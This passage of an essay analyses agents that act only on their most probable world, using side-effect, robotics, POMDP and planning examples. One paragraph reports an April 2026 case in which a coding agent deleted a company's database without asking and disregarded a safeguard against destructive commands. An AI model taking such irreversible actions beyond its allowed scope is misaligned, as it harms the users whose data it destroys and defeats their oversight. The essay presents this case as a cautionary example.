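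Evidence might never displace such a model. Suppose the universal machine takes 20 bits to describe, and the true model takes 150 bits as a separate machine but only 100 bits as a program for the universal machine. If each extra bit halves the prior, the universal machine starts out 2¹³⁰ times more probable than the true model. It runs the true model's program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it gives any sequence of observations at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the true model gives it. The evidence can therefore favour the true model by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰, so the universal machine remains at least 2³⁰ (about a billion) times more probable, however many observations the agent makes.

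Cohen had hoped that a MAP planner would be immune to simulated beings who made up a small part of a mixture. If the MAP model is itself a mixture, the agent's plans take them into account again. The prior he adopted in May 2019, which depended on the number of states, seems open to the same objection. The memory penalty in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* penalises a universal machine, which needs memory to run other programs, but such a machine could still average over all the programs that fit within its memory limit. If BoMAI's MAP model were a mixture of this kind, the theorem that BoMAI eventually becomes unambitious would still hold, provided that the Space Requirements assumption holds for universal machines too. But BoMAI would no longer be an example of an agent that ignores all possibilities except one.

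### My Favourite Theory

Moral philosophers have debated a very similar rule, called My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct follows the one they find most probable. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people do something like this when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly.

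A standard objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.55 in one moral theory and 0.45 in another. An act is worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, while the alternative is worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory recommends the act, although its expected value is 3.2 and the alternative's is 4. Gustafsson replies that this calculation assumes a common scale for the two theories' values, and moral theories typically don't provide one. My Favourite Theory appeals to some philosophers partly because it doesn't need such a scale.

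The objection about individuation has the same structure as the umbrella problem. Suppose a person has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory that forbids breaking promises. If breaking a promise would do more good, acting on the favourite theory means breaking it. The person then learns that utilitarians disagree about whether to maximise total or average well-being, and splits the 0.6 equally between the two versions. The theory that forbids breaking promises is now the favourite, even though breaking this promise is still right under both versions of utilitarianism.

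In 2014, Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories count as versions of the same theory if and only if the person choosing is certain of never facing a situation in which the theories prescribe different things. Anyone who might face a choice that affects the size of the population should therefore treat total and average utilitarianism as separate theories. Such a person then follows the promise-keeping theory, and at least that answer is no longer arbitrary.

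William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on moral uncertainty, answered with a counterexample. Suppose someone is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but doesn't know exactly how much more. They have a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which could disagree with one another in some future choice. If they follow their favourite theory, they would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism recommend something else.

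Gustafsson thinks this objection must rely on one of two ideas. The first is that we should do whatever is most likely to be right, an approach known as My Favourite Option, but this can make a person's choices cyclical. The second is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, but then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can use it. A critic might object only to letting a theory with a tiny credence determine the choice. Gustafsson regards this as a weaker form of My Favourite Option that leads to the same cycles, just as requiring a supermajority in an election makes voting paradoxes rarer but doesn't prevent them. He accepts that his principle may be biased against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact priority given to the worse off, but suggests that theories may deserve to lose credibility for being arbitrary.

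He has since rejected My Favourite Theory for a different reason. When a person expects their credences to change, My Favourite Theory can require a plan that is worse in expectation than another available plan according to every theory they take seriously.

### Do the replies work for worlds?

Gustafsson and Torpman's principle would also give an agent a definite list of worlds. Two states would count as one only if the agent were certain never to face a decision in which the best act differed between them. Light and heavy rain would be separate states, because the agent might one day have to choose between taking an umbrella and staying indoors. Almost any two states that differ in something the agent might have to deal with would be separate too. The principle therefore leads the agent towards the finest partition. In the case of the hundred hazards, the agent would choose its act solely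 by what is best in a state with a probability of 6.5 × 10⁻²³.

The suggestion that arbitrary theories should lose credibility doesn't help here. An unexplained number might make a moral theory less plausible, but a wet day has to have some exact amount of rain. The agent's probability of 0.6 for rain already accounts for any doubts about it, so listing the amounts separately gives no reason to expect a dry day.

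My Favourite Option instead groups possible worlds by which act is best in them. Taking the umbrella is best with probability 0.6 however finely the agent divides the rain, so the agent takes it. But the choice now depends on how the agent divides up its acts. Suppose it has a small umbrella that is slightly better in light rain and a large one that is slightly better in heavy rain, and each is best with probability 0.3. Going without is best with probability 0.4, so the agent again goes without, despite a 0.6 chance of rain.

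Comparing the acts two at a time would solve this, because taking either umbrella is better than taking none with probability 0.6. But it can also produce the circles that Gustafsson describes. Suppose there are three equally probable states. From best to worst, the acts rank A, B, C in the first, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. Then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, each with probability 2/3.

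A designer could instead choose a partition by hand and keep to it. Gustafsson would allow this if some grouping were clearly the right one. It would at least make the agent's behaviour predictable, but the designer would need to know in advance which distinctions matter for every decision the agent might face. A partition that suits decisions about umbrellas may be wrong for decisions about hazards.

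The most natural version of My Favourite Theory to borrow is one that Gustafsson attributes to the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It groups together all the theories whose values we can compare. A person follows the most probable group and weighs the theories within it by their probabilities. This differs from weighing all the theories together only if some of them can't be compared. The agents considered here measure the outcomes in every world with the same utility function, so all their worlds belong in one group, and an agent that followed Tarsney's version would maximise expected utility.

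## What harms does the rule overlook?

One hope for the most-probable-world rule is that it would reduce side effects, the consequences of an act that are not part of its goal. It does reduce those that come from plans aimed at unlikely payoffs. For example, a broom that stops guarding a full cauldron won't flood the workshop by trying to keep it full. But many side effects come from ordinary plans with likely payoffs. The rule doesn't prevent the probable ones, and it makes the agent ignore those that are possible but not probable.

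### A vase in the way

In *Worrying about the Vase*, the AI safety researcher TurnTrout quotes an example from Amodei and colleagues in which an agent has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the agent earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. This happens in the most probable world too, so an agent that follows the rule breaks the vase just as an expected-utility maximiser would.

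TurnTrout's remedy is an impact measure that penalises changes to the world. Suppose moving the box is worth 1, going around the vase reduces that by 0.1, and breaking the vase carries a penalty of 5. If the direct route is certain to break the vase, both a maximiser and an agent following the state version go around it. If the probability is only 0.3, the maximiser still goes around, because the direct route has an expected utility of 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5, against 0.9 for the detour. The other agent considers only the most probable state, in which the vase stays upright, so it compares 1 with 0.9 and takes the direct route, however large the penalty is. The rule therefore not only fails to replace the usual defence against side effects but also weakens it.

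### The demolition case

Much more than a vase can be at stake. Suppose an agent has to demolish a building and believes with probability 0.95 that it is empty. It can demolish the building now or check first, which causes a short delay. If the agent finds anyone inside, it waits for them to leave.

| | Empty (0.95) | Occupied (0.05) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demolish now | 1 | −1,000 | −49.05 |
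| Check first | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An expected-utility maximiser checks whether anyone is in the building before demolishing it. An agent that acts on the most probable world assumes the building is empty, so it sees no benefit in checking and demolishes it straight away, for a utility of 1 instead of 0.99. It accepts a 5% chance of disaster to gain 0.01 in utility.

A maximiser would also skip the check, but only if the probability that someone is inside were below 0.01/1,001, or about 1 in 100,000. If the harm were ten times worse, that threshold would fall to about 1 in a million. Under the rule, the threshold is one half in both cases.

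People also adjust their thresholds to the stakes in everyday decisions. In an example from *On expected utility, part 2*, someone wants to go for a walk, but deer may come and eat the garden if nobody stays to guard it. If the garden is worth ten walks, a maximiser stays when the chance of deer is above 10%. If it is worth a hundred walks, the threshold falls to 1%. An agent following the rule goes for the walk in either case, unless deer are more likely than not.

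*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies the same principle to AI risk: the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. One objection is that this would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed that the harm was large enough, as in Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The same reply applies to the demolition case, because an agent can dismiss a mugger who claims magic powers and still take seriously a one-in-twenty chance that a building is occupied.

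Something similar to the demolition case happened in April 2026, when the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses (Farrant 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*). According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials and didn't ask for confirmation. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, although PocketOS later recovered the data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent's answer included "I guessed instead of verifying." Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading such text as evidence of real understanding. There is no sign that the agent followed the most-probable-world rule, but it made the same kind of mistake by acting on a guess that put the company's data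 at risk when asking would have taken little effort.

### Robots that act on their most likely position

More direct evidence comes from robotics. *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces* (Brooks, 2007) compared two planners for a robot that has a map but only an uncertain estimate of its position on it. One planner found the robot's most likely position once a second and plotted a route to the goal as if that position were certain. The other used the whole probability distribution over positions. The robot earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for entering a hazard zone.

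In one simulated task, the direct route began with a sharp turn, and a robot that turned slightly too far would drive into a hazard. The first planner took this route and failed in 15 of 40 runs. The second took a longer route past landmarks and never failed. On real robots, the first planner completed 3 of 11 laps of a circuit and the second completed 27 of 31. In one failure, the first planner treated the robot's position as perfectly safe even though there was a considerable probability that the robot was inside the hazard.

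On three of the four legs of the simulated circuit, where there was little danger, both planners succeeded in all 40 runs, and the first earned only 0.6 to 0.7 points more because it drove more directly. It did much worse than the second on the remaining leg, where a small error mattered.

### Small risks add up

An agent following the rule can do great harm even if each of its decisions looks reasonable. Suppose it carries out 100 independent tasks, each with a 1% chance of causing harm. In every task, the world without harm has a probability of 0.99, so the agent never takes precautions. The chance that at least one task causes harm is

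1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Suppose each precaution lowers utility by 1 and each harm lowers it by 1,000. Over a hundred tasks, the agent avoids a loss of 100 by taking no precautions but can expect to lose 1,000, because on average one of the tasks will go wrong.

Considering all the tasks at once doesn't necessarily help. As with the hundred hazards, the most probable single course of events is that nothing goes wrong, which here has a probability of 0.37.

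Risk regulators have a related practice, the de minimis principle, which allows them to ignore risks below some small threshold. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that even this is a mistake. Suppose a regulator ignores any risk of death below one in a million, and a new chemical exposes ten million people to a risk just below that. The regulator would ignore the risk to each person, although about ten people will probably die. The regulator could instead apply the threshold to the whole population, but would then have to account for long-term effects and for every other chemical that might come into use, which Lundgren and Stefánsson think nobody could do in practice.

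They also object that the principle ignores precautions that have no downside. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical except that one slightly increases the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If the risk is below the threshold, the principle treats the paints as equally good. The most-probable-world rule does the same, unless it breaks ties by expected utility.

The most-probable-world rule can ignore a risk of 49%, so arguments for ignoring very small risks give it little support. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) discusses a reply by Aven and Seif, who consider the de minimis principle useful for handling risk in practice. Ignoring a one-in-a-million risk may save enough effort to be worthwhile.

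Another proposal is to ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation, instead of improbable ones. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, point out that the most abnormal outcomes can also be the most harmful. An extreme level of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, is both more abnormal and more dangerous than a moderate level. An agent that considers only the most probable world also ignores the worst outcomes wherever they are the rarest.

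Repeated risks are especially serious if the harm is irreversible, because later successes can't make up for it. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that small, apparently reasonable risks of this kind eventually make harm certain. If an action might severely harm the public at large, they would require near-certainty that it is safe. To avoid paralysis, they limit this requirement to specific kinds of risk.

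### How much can the rule lose?

If utilities are bounded, so is the rule's loss. Let p be the probability of the most probable state s*, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible utilities. Let a* be the act that the rule selects and b the act with the highest expected utility. Then

EU(b) − EU(a*) = p × [u(b, s*) − u(a*, s*)] + Σ p(s) × [u(b, s) − u(a*, s)]

where the sum runs over every state except s*. The first term can't be positive, because a* is the best act in s*. In each of the other states, b can be better than a* by at most R, and the probabilities of those states add up to 1 − p. Therefore

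EU(b) − EU(a*) ≤ (1 − p) × R

In the demolition case, the bound is 0.05 × 1,001 = 50.05. The actual loss is 0.99 + 49.05 = 50.04, so the rule does almost as badly as the bound allows.

The bound also holds for the version of the rule that uses models, where p is the posterior probability of the MAP model and the expected utility within each model replaces u. For BoMAI, with 100-step episodes and a MAP model whose posterior probability is 0.99, the bound is one unit of reward per episode. It does not cover harms that BoMAI's reward leaves out.

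The bound can be large even when p is high, because it also depends on R, the gap between the best and worst outcomes. At p = 0.95, the rule's expected loss is at most 5% of R. If the worst a delivery robot can do is arrive an hour late, the bound is an average delay of three minutes. If the worst outcome is a death, the bound is as bad as a 5% chance of a death. Losses also add up over many decisions. In the example of the 100 tasks, the bound is 10 per task, or 1,000 in total, and the agent's expected loss is 900.

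When the states are fully specified, p is often tiny and the bound is close to R. The bound is then almost uninformative, since no choice could lose more than R.

If utilities are unbounded, R is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Suppose the utility of demolishing an occupied building is −H instead of −1,000. The loss is then 0.04 + 0.05 × H, which grows without limit as H does, and the same would happen at any p below 1. But a maximiser is most exposed to Pascal's mugging when its utilities are unbounded, so the rule is most useful against the mugger when there is no limit to what an agent might lose by following it.

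### Rewarding precautions

A designer could try to repair the rule by writing precautions into the utility function. With a bonus of 0.02 for checking, the demolition agent gets 1.01 if it checks and 1 if it doesn't, so it checks. The bonus must reward the check itself, because a larger penalty for killing someone would only change the utility in a state that the agent ignores.

A bonus for checking a building before demolishing it prevents the disaster, but the agent then checks every building, even one it watched people seal an hour ago. If it can earn the bonus repeatedly, it may go on checking instead of demolishing anything. The designer also has to think of every useful precaution in advance. To match each bonus to the danger, the designer would have to multiply the probability of each harm by its size, which brings back the expected-utility calculation.

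### Fixed constraints

Another repair is to forbid certain acts outright. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute constraints, which apply however much value a forbidden act might produce. Barrington argues that an AI attempting mass murder is more likely to be severely misaligned than to have correctly worked out that this maximises expected value. A constraint can protect against such mistakes without anyone having to quantify the harm.

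For an agent following the rule, the constraint has to apply to its actions, not their possible results. "Never kill anyone" wouldn't stop the demolition, because nobody dies in the most probable world. Brooks's first planner had a similar constraint. It treated hazard zones as solid obstacles and never plotted a route through one, but the robot still drove into them because its actual position differed from the one the planner used.

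The constraint "Never demolish a building without checking it" would work, because the agent knows whether it has checked. But the agent would wait to check even if the building were about to collapse onto a busy street. The agent also has to obey the constraint in practice. According to Farrant, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database disregarded a safeguard against running destructive commands without the user's approval.

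A constraint could instead limit the probability of harm, but the agent would then have to consider less probable worlds too, and small risks could still add up. An agent that accepts a 1 in 100,000 risk of harm on each of 100,000 independent occasions has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

### Requiring confidence

The designer could also let the agent use the rule only when p is above some threshold t, and otherwise have it maximise expected utility or ask a person. This limits the loss from each use of the rule to (1 − t) × R. With a threshold of 0.99, the broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can still stop, while the agent whose bid for power has a 60% chance of success weighs the risk of failure again.

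The same threshold would be too low for demolition. An agent 99.1% sure that the building was empty would demolish it, at an expected utility of about −8. To keep the loss below 0.01, the threshold would have to be about 0.99999. The designer therefore needs to know how bad the outcomes could be in the worlds the agent ignores. *Big Bang, Low Bar* also observes that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, which makes such a high threshold difficult to apply.

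An agent may rarely be entitled to that much confidence. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines arguments that the Large Hadron Collider is safe, separates the probability of a disaster X into two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Even if a sound safety argument would make disaster almost impossible, the argument may be flawed, and the probability of a flaw is often above 1 in 1,000. Suppose the demolition agent has an apparently conclusive argument that the building is empty, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. If the argument is flawed, there is a 5% chance that someone is inside. The overall probability that someone is inside is then at least 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000, which is five times too high to skip the check. The agent could lower this probability with independent evidence, but not by stating the same argument more confidently.

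The agent could also save its full calculations for dangerous situations. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, tested this approach on planners that, much like the rule, consider only the most likely outcome of each action. In their example, a robot on a pavement has a 10% chance of sliding into the street at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. If its planner ignores sliding, a robot that slides has to work out a new plan in traffic.

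Their alternative considers every outcome when a dangerous state is likely enough to follow, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. They counted how often each planner reached a dangerous state without a plan. Averaged over the problems of each type, the results were:

| | Most likely outcome only | Two outcomes per action | All outcomes near danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging an electric car (4 problems) | 16.0 | 8.5 | 0 |
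| Racetrack (6 problems) | 23.6 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Sailing (6 problems) | 38.0 | 20.4 | 4.1 |

The selective planner also had lower costs, 0.3% to 17% above the optimum, compared with 9% to 88% for the planner that considered only the most likely outcomes. It still took 21% to nearly 100% less time than planning with every outcome throughout.

But someone has to describe in advance what makes a state dangerous, and the planner needs a threshold for when to consider every outcome. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein set the threshold at a 25% chance of reaching a dangerous state. With the same threshold, the demolition agent would still ignore its 5% chance of killing someone.

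## When does such an agent fail to gather the information it needs?

The demolition agent skips its check because, in the only world it considers, the check would find nobody. An agent that treats one state as certain has the same reason to skip every check. It therefore will not snoop or experiment just to become surer of something, but it also acts on guesses it could easily have tested.

### Why information is worth nothing in a single world

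The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it can observe something before it chooses:

VOI = Σ P(o) × max EU(a | o) − max EU(a)

The sum runs over every possible observation o, and EU(a | o) is the expected utility of act a after the agent updates on o. The value is positive only if some observation would change the agent's choice.

Suppose an AI assistant has to send a report to someone who wants it in English with probability 0.8 and in French with probability 0.2. Sending it in the right language has utility 10, and sending it in the wrong one has utility 0. If the assistant sends English without asking, its expected utility is 8. If it asks first, it is sure to get 10, minus any utility lost by asking. The answer is therefore worth 2, and an expected-utility maximiser asks as long as asking loses less than that. An assistant that treats "English" as certain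 expects 10 whether or not it learns the answer, so it values the answer at zero and doesn't ask, however little utility asking would lose.

The agent also has no reason to read the person's private mail for the information it lacks, which a maximiser might do if nothing in its utility function counted against doing so. The rule removes the motive to pry, but it also removes the motive to ask, which a designer would usually want to keep.

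The assistant still updates on evidence that happens to reach it. But it never plans for the possibility of changing its mind, so it won't pay for evidence or wait for it.

An agent that maximises expected utility within its most probable (MAP) model will still give up some reward to learn what that model leaves uncertain. It won't do so to learn whether the model itself is right, which is why BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor.

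### The tiger problem

Researchers use partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, to study the choice between acting and gathering information. Unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent cannot see its current state. It gets only observations, whose probabilities depend on the state and on the agent's last action. The agent assigns a probability to each state and updates these probabilities, called its "belief state", by Bayes' rule.

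A POMDP has no separate category of information-gathering actions, because any action can change the world, reveal something about it, or both. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down at a junction to see what the pedestrians will do. The car loses a little time but can then cross with a better idea of their intentions.

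Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, consider letting the agent remember only the most probable state. They accept that this might work in some cases but not in general, because a lost robot may need to ask for directions or read a map, and to do that it has to know that it is lost. They illustrate the penalty for gathering information with an agent facing two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a reward is behind the other. Opening the door with the reward gives the agent +10, and opening the tiger's door gives it −100. The agent can also listen, which gives it −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger placed at random.

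| What the agent has heard | Probability of the likelier side | Expected reward from opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | −45 |
| One sound | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two sounds that agree | 0.97 | 6.7 |

The second row is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so one sound is not enough to make opening a door worthwhile, even though it leaves the agent fairly confident. For the third row, Bayes' rule gives 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

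Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the best long-run policy is to keep listening until the tiger has sounded two more times on one side than on the other. An agent that does this listens about 2.7 times per round on average and finds the reward 97% of the time, so it gains about 4 per round.

An agent following the most-probable-world rule never listens. If the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door at once yields 10, while listening first yields only 9, and the same holds with the sides reversed. The two states are equally probable at the start, so the agent needs a tie-break, but whichever state it picks, it opens a door at an expected loss of 45. If it heard one sound for free, it would open the door on the opposite side from the sound, at an expected loss of 6.5.

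Listening is the best act at the start, even though it is not the best act in either state. Many ways of gathering information are like this, because someone who already knew the answer would not bother with them. My Favourite Option also fails here, because it chooses the act most likely to be best in the actual state, and listening has no chance of being that act.

### Robots in offices

Acting on the most likely state has nonetheless worked on real robots. In 1994, Illah Nourbakhsh, Rob Powers and Stan Birchfield of Stanford entered a robot called DERVISH in an office delivery contest. According to the Stanford University News Service, it was the only one of 11 robots to complete the task in the finals. Each robot had a schematic map of the office without dimensions.

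DERVISH kept a list of the places it might be, with a weight for each. It planned a route from the most likely place and replanned if the most likely place was no longer on that route. Assuming a single position greatly reduced the computation. With four actions and fifteen possible sensor readings, a ten-step plan from one assumed position required searching 4¹⁰ possibilities, or about a million, while a plan that allowed for every series of readings would have required searching 60¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁷.

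This method works well in corridors because driving forward is usually right wherever the robot is along the corridor, and new doors and junctions soon correct a mistaken guess. DERVISH's designers recognised that the same approach could be deadly near a staircase. They also made an exception for when DERVISH thought it was outside the goal room but another position was nearly as likely. In that case, it drove to the end of the corridor to check where it was, then came back.

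Because computing the optimal policy is generally intractable, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996), in *Acting Uncertainty*, compared several such shortcuts in simulation and on a robot. Bowyer (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, describes their methods and the simulations. One is the most-likely-state method. In another, each state votes for its best action with a weight equal to its probability. A third, Q-MDP, averages the value of each action over all the states, but assumes that the robot will know its state after the next step.

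The most-likely-state method was the most robust in simulations of a robot in four office set-ups, with results averaged over 250 trials. The robot earned 1 for declaring that it had arrived when it was at the goal and 0 for anything else, and each trial lasted at most 300 steps. Voting and Q-MDP both did badly when the robot started with no idea where it was. A robot that commits to one guess at least moves, and may see something that corrects the guess.

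These rewards penalised guessing only lightly. A false declaration of arrival lost the robot only time, whereas a wrong guess in the tiger problem carries a penalty of 100. *Finding Approximate POMDP solutions Through Belief Compression* (2011) counted false declarations as failures of the policy. It reports that in a simulated corridor, a robot using the most-likely-state method could not tell which way it was facing and declared the goal in the wrong place about half the time. A planner that used a compressed summary of the whole belief state did not make this mistake.

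Cassandra and colleagues also designed methods that switch to gathering information when the robot is too uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ b(s) × log b(s)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s. Entropy is 0 when one state is certain and highest when all are equally probable. One of the methods applies this formula to the votes for each action. If the entropy of the votes is below a threshold, the robot takes the winning action. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects will leave it least uncertain about its state.

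In the tiger problem, the votes have an entropy of 1 bit at the start, 0.61 bits after one sound and 0.20 bits after two that agree. With a threshold of 0.4 bits, the agent would listen until one side led by two sounds, which is the optimal policy. But entropy doesn't depend on the stakes. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 10,000 instead of 100, the agent would still open a door after two sounds that agree, at an expected loss of about 292. As with the confidence threshold for demolition, someone has to set the entropy threshold with the worst outcome in mind.

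Some robot planners from 2026 use other methods to get the robot to gather information. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) has the robot plan for the smallest set of likely states whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, this set would include both tiger positions after one sound, but only one position after two agreeing sounds. The robot in *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) can remove a cover or look from another viewpoint before it grasps an object, or decline to grasp it. It plans up to three of these information-gathering actions ahead.

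*POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (2026) compared planners that followed fixed paths with one that updated its beliefs about the minerals around it and made detours to resolve doubts. The updating planner gained 0.760 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the best fixed-path planner gained 0.305 over a path of similar length. The fixed-path planners did not act on a most likely state, so this is only indirect evidence about acting on the most probable world. For agents built on language models, *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that keeping explicit probabilities helps more than keeping a written summary of what the agent believes.

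### When a best guess is enough

In linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, acting on the most probable value is optimal partly because uncertainty adds the same expected loss whatever the agent does. Over many steps, it also matters that the agent's actions don't affect how much it learns.

Suppose an agent's belief about its position is a bell curve with variance v. It moves by an amount a, random disturbances add a variance of q, and it then reads a sensor whose error has variance r. Its new variance v′ is given by

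1/v′ = 1/(v + q) + 1/r

The move a doesn't appear in this formula, so if v is 4, q is 1 and r is 5, the new variance is 2.5 wherever the agent goes. The agent can't learn more about its position by taking a detour, so it can steer as if its most probable position were the true one. Engineers call this property certainty equivalence.

The tiger problem meets neither condition. Uncertainty about where the tiger is lowers the agent's expected reward if it opens a door but not if it listens, and the agent can find out where the tiger is only by listening.

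Even in a linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, the agent would undervalue a better sensor. Suppose it could pay to reduce r from 5 to 1.25. That would lower the new variance from 2.5 to 1 and the expected squared error by 1.5, so a maximiser would pay up to 1.5 for the sensor. An agent that treats its estimate as certain expects no error with either sensor, so it would pay nothing.

Certainty equivalence also generally fails if the agent doesn't know how strongly its actions affect the world. A small action may then reveal less than a large one, so the agent's actions affect how much it learns.

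### Settling on a wrong estimate

An agent that always acts on its current best estimate can settle permanently on a wrong one. This failure is known as incomplete learning. Lai and Robbins studied it in control problems, and den Boer and Zwart studied it in pricing.

For example, a seller might have two models of demand. In model 1, which has probability 0.6, average weekly sales at price p are 10 − p. In model 2, which has probability 0.4, they are 7.5 − 0.5p. Sales vary randomly around the average in the same way in both models.

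| Price | Sales in model 1 | Sales in model 2 | Revenue in model 1 | Revenue in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 18.75 | 28.13 |

A seller who acts on the more probable model charges 5, the best price in model 1. Both models predict average sales of 5 at that price, so the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 whatever the seller observes. If model 2 is true, the seller loses about 3.13 a week for ever.

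A trial week at 7.5 would bring in an expected 22.5, which is 2.5 less than usual. If the trial showed which model was true, it would raise expected revenue by 0.4 × 3.13, or 1.25, in every later week, recovering the 2.5 in two weeks. An expected-utility maximiser who planned more than two weeks beyond the trial would run it. A seller who treats model 1 as certain expects the trial to lose 6.25 and bring no later benefit.

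The two models agree exactly at the chosen price here, but incomplete learning doesn't depend on such a coincidence. A seller who estimates demand from past sales may change the price less and less as the estimate settles. The seller then sees sales at almost the same price every week, and learns very little about how they would respond to a different one. A seller can avoid this by varying the price deliberately.

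An agent that maximises expected utility can also stop experimenting too early, as AIXI does when another try no longer seems worth the sacrifice. But it stops when the expected benefit is too small, while an agent that acts on the most probable world expects no benefit from experimenting in the first place. The assistant that sends its reports in English could keep doing so for years if the reader never complained.

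### Planning without surprises

An agent can also apply the rule to its own actions, by assuming that each will have its most likely outcome. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that does this. It removes all chance from a problem by keeping only the most likely outcome of each action, then passes the simplified problem to a fast conventional planner called FF. It follows FF's plan until something unexpected happens, and plans again from there.

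This version of FF-Replan won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, to general surprise. Each planner had 15 minutes to attempt each problem up to 30 times. The table shows how many attempts succeeded on some of the problems.

| Problem | What can go wrong | FF-Replan | Best other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering boxes (each of 5 problems) | A lorry may go to the wrong city | 30 | 30 |
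| Driving, with roadside help | A flat tyre causes a delay | 30 | 30 |
| Driving, without roadside help | A flat tyre with no spare ends the journey | 7 | 30 |
| Stacking exploding blocks | A block may destroy the table or another block | 3 | 0 |
| Towers of Hanoi, with a risky shortcut | Moving two discs at once may lead to a dead end | 0 | 17 |
| Air travel | Each step has a very small chance of success | 0 | 30 |

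FF-Replan does well when a surprise only causes a delay. A lorry in the wrong city can drive back, so the planner doesn't have to prepare for this. It does badly when a surprise leads to a dead end, because it replans only after the surprise, when it is too late. In the driving problem without roadside help, one route has spare tyres along it and the other has none. A flat tyre is never the most likely outcome, so the planner ignores the spares when choosing a route.

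FF-Replan fails on the air travel problem for the opposite reason. The traveller has to repeat an action until it works, but each attempt will most likely do nothing. In FF-Replan's simplified problem, the action never works, so no plan reaches the destination. If the chance of success were 5%, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed with a probability of over 99%. An agent that ignores improbable outcomes won't try an action that is unlikely to work, even when it can repeat the action as often as it likes.

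Yoon and colleagues also tested a version that lets the planner pick any possible outcome of an action, however unlikely. It solved the air travel problem in all 30 attempts but the driving problem in only 7, because it could pick the outcome in which no tyre goes flat. On problems from the 2006 competition, the original version failed every attempt in three of the nine domains, while the optimistic version succeeded in 51% to 71% of attempts there. Yoon and colleagues attribute FF-Replan's success partly to the competitions, in which most problems did not test the full difficulty of planning with chance.

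Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, note that plans based only on each action's most likely outcome can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. They treat this method as one extreme of a range, where the planner considers one outcome per action and prepares for no exceptions. A planner can instead consider several outcomes per action, or prepare for a limited number of exceptions and replan only if more occur. They found that either change could improve results. For example, a driver who prepares for even one flat tyre has a reason to take the route with spares.

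A planner can consider several futures and still have no reason to gather information. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) presents a planner that samples many possible futures and finds a plan for each as if that future were known in advance. It outperformed FF-Replan on many problems. But a plan made with the future already known never includes an action taken only to gather information. If such a planner faced the two doors and each sampled future specified where the tiger was, none of its plans would include listening.

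## Can such an agent be exploited, and would it keep the rule?

An agent that acts on the most probable world doesn't plan for a change of mind, but new evidence can still change which world it considers most probable. Someone who foresees the change might profit from it, and the agent itself might want to prevent it. Whether either can happen depends mostly on which version of the rule the agent follows.

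### Money pumps

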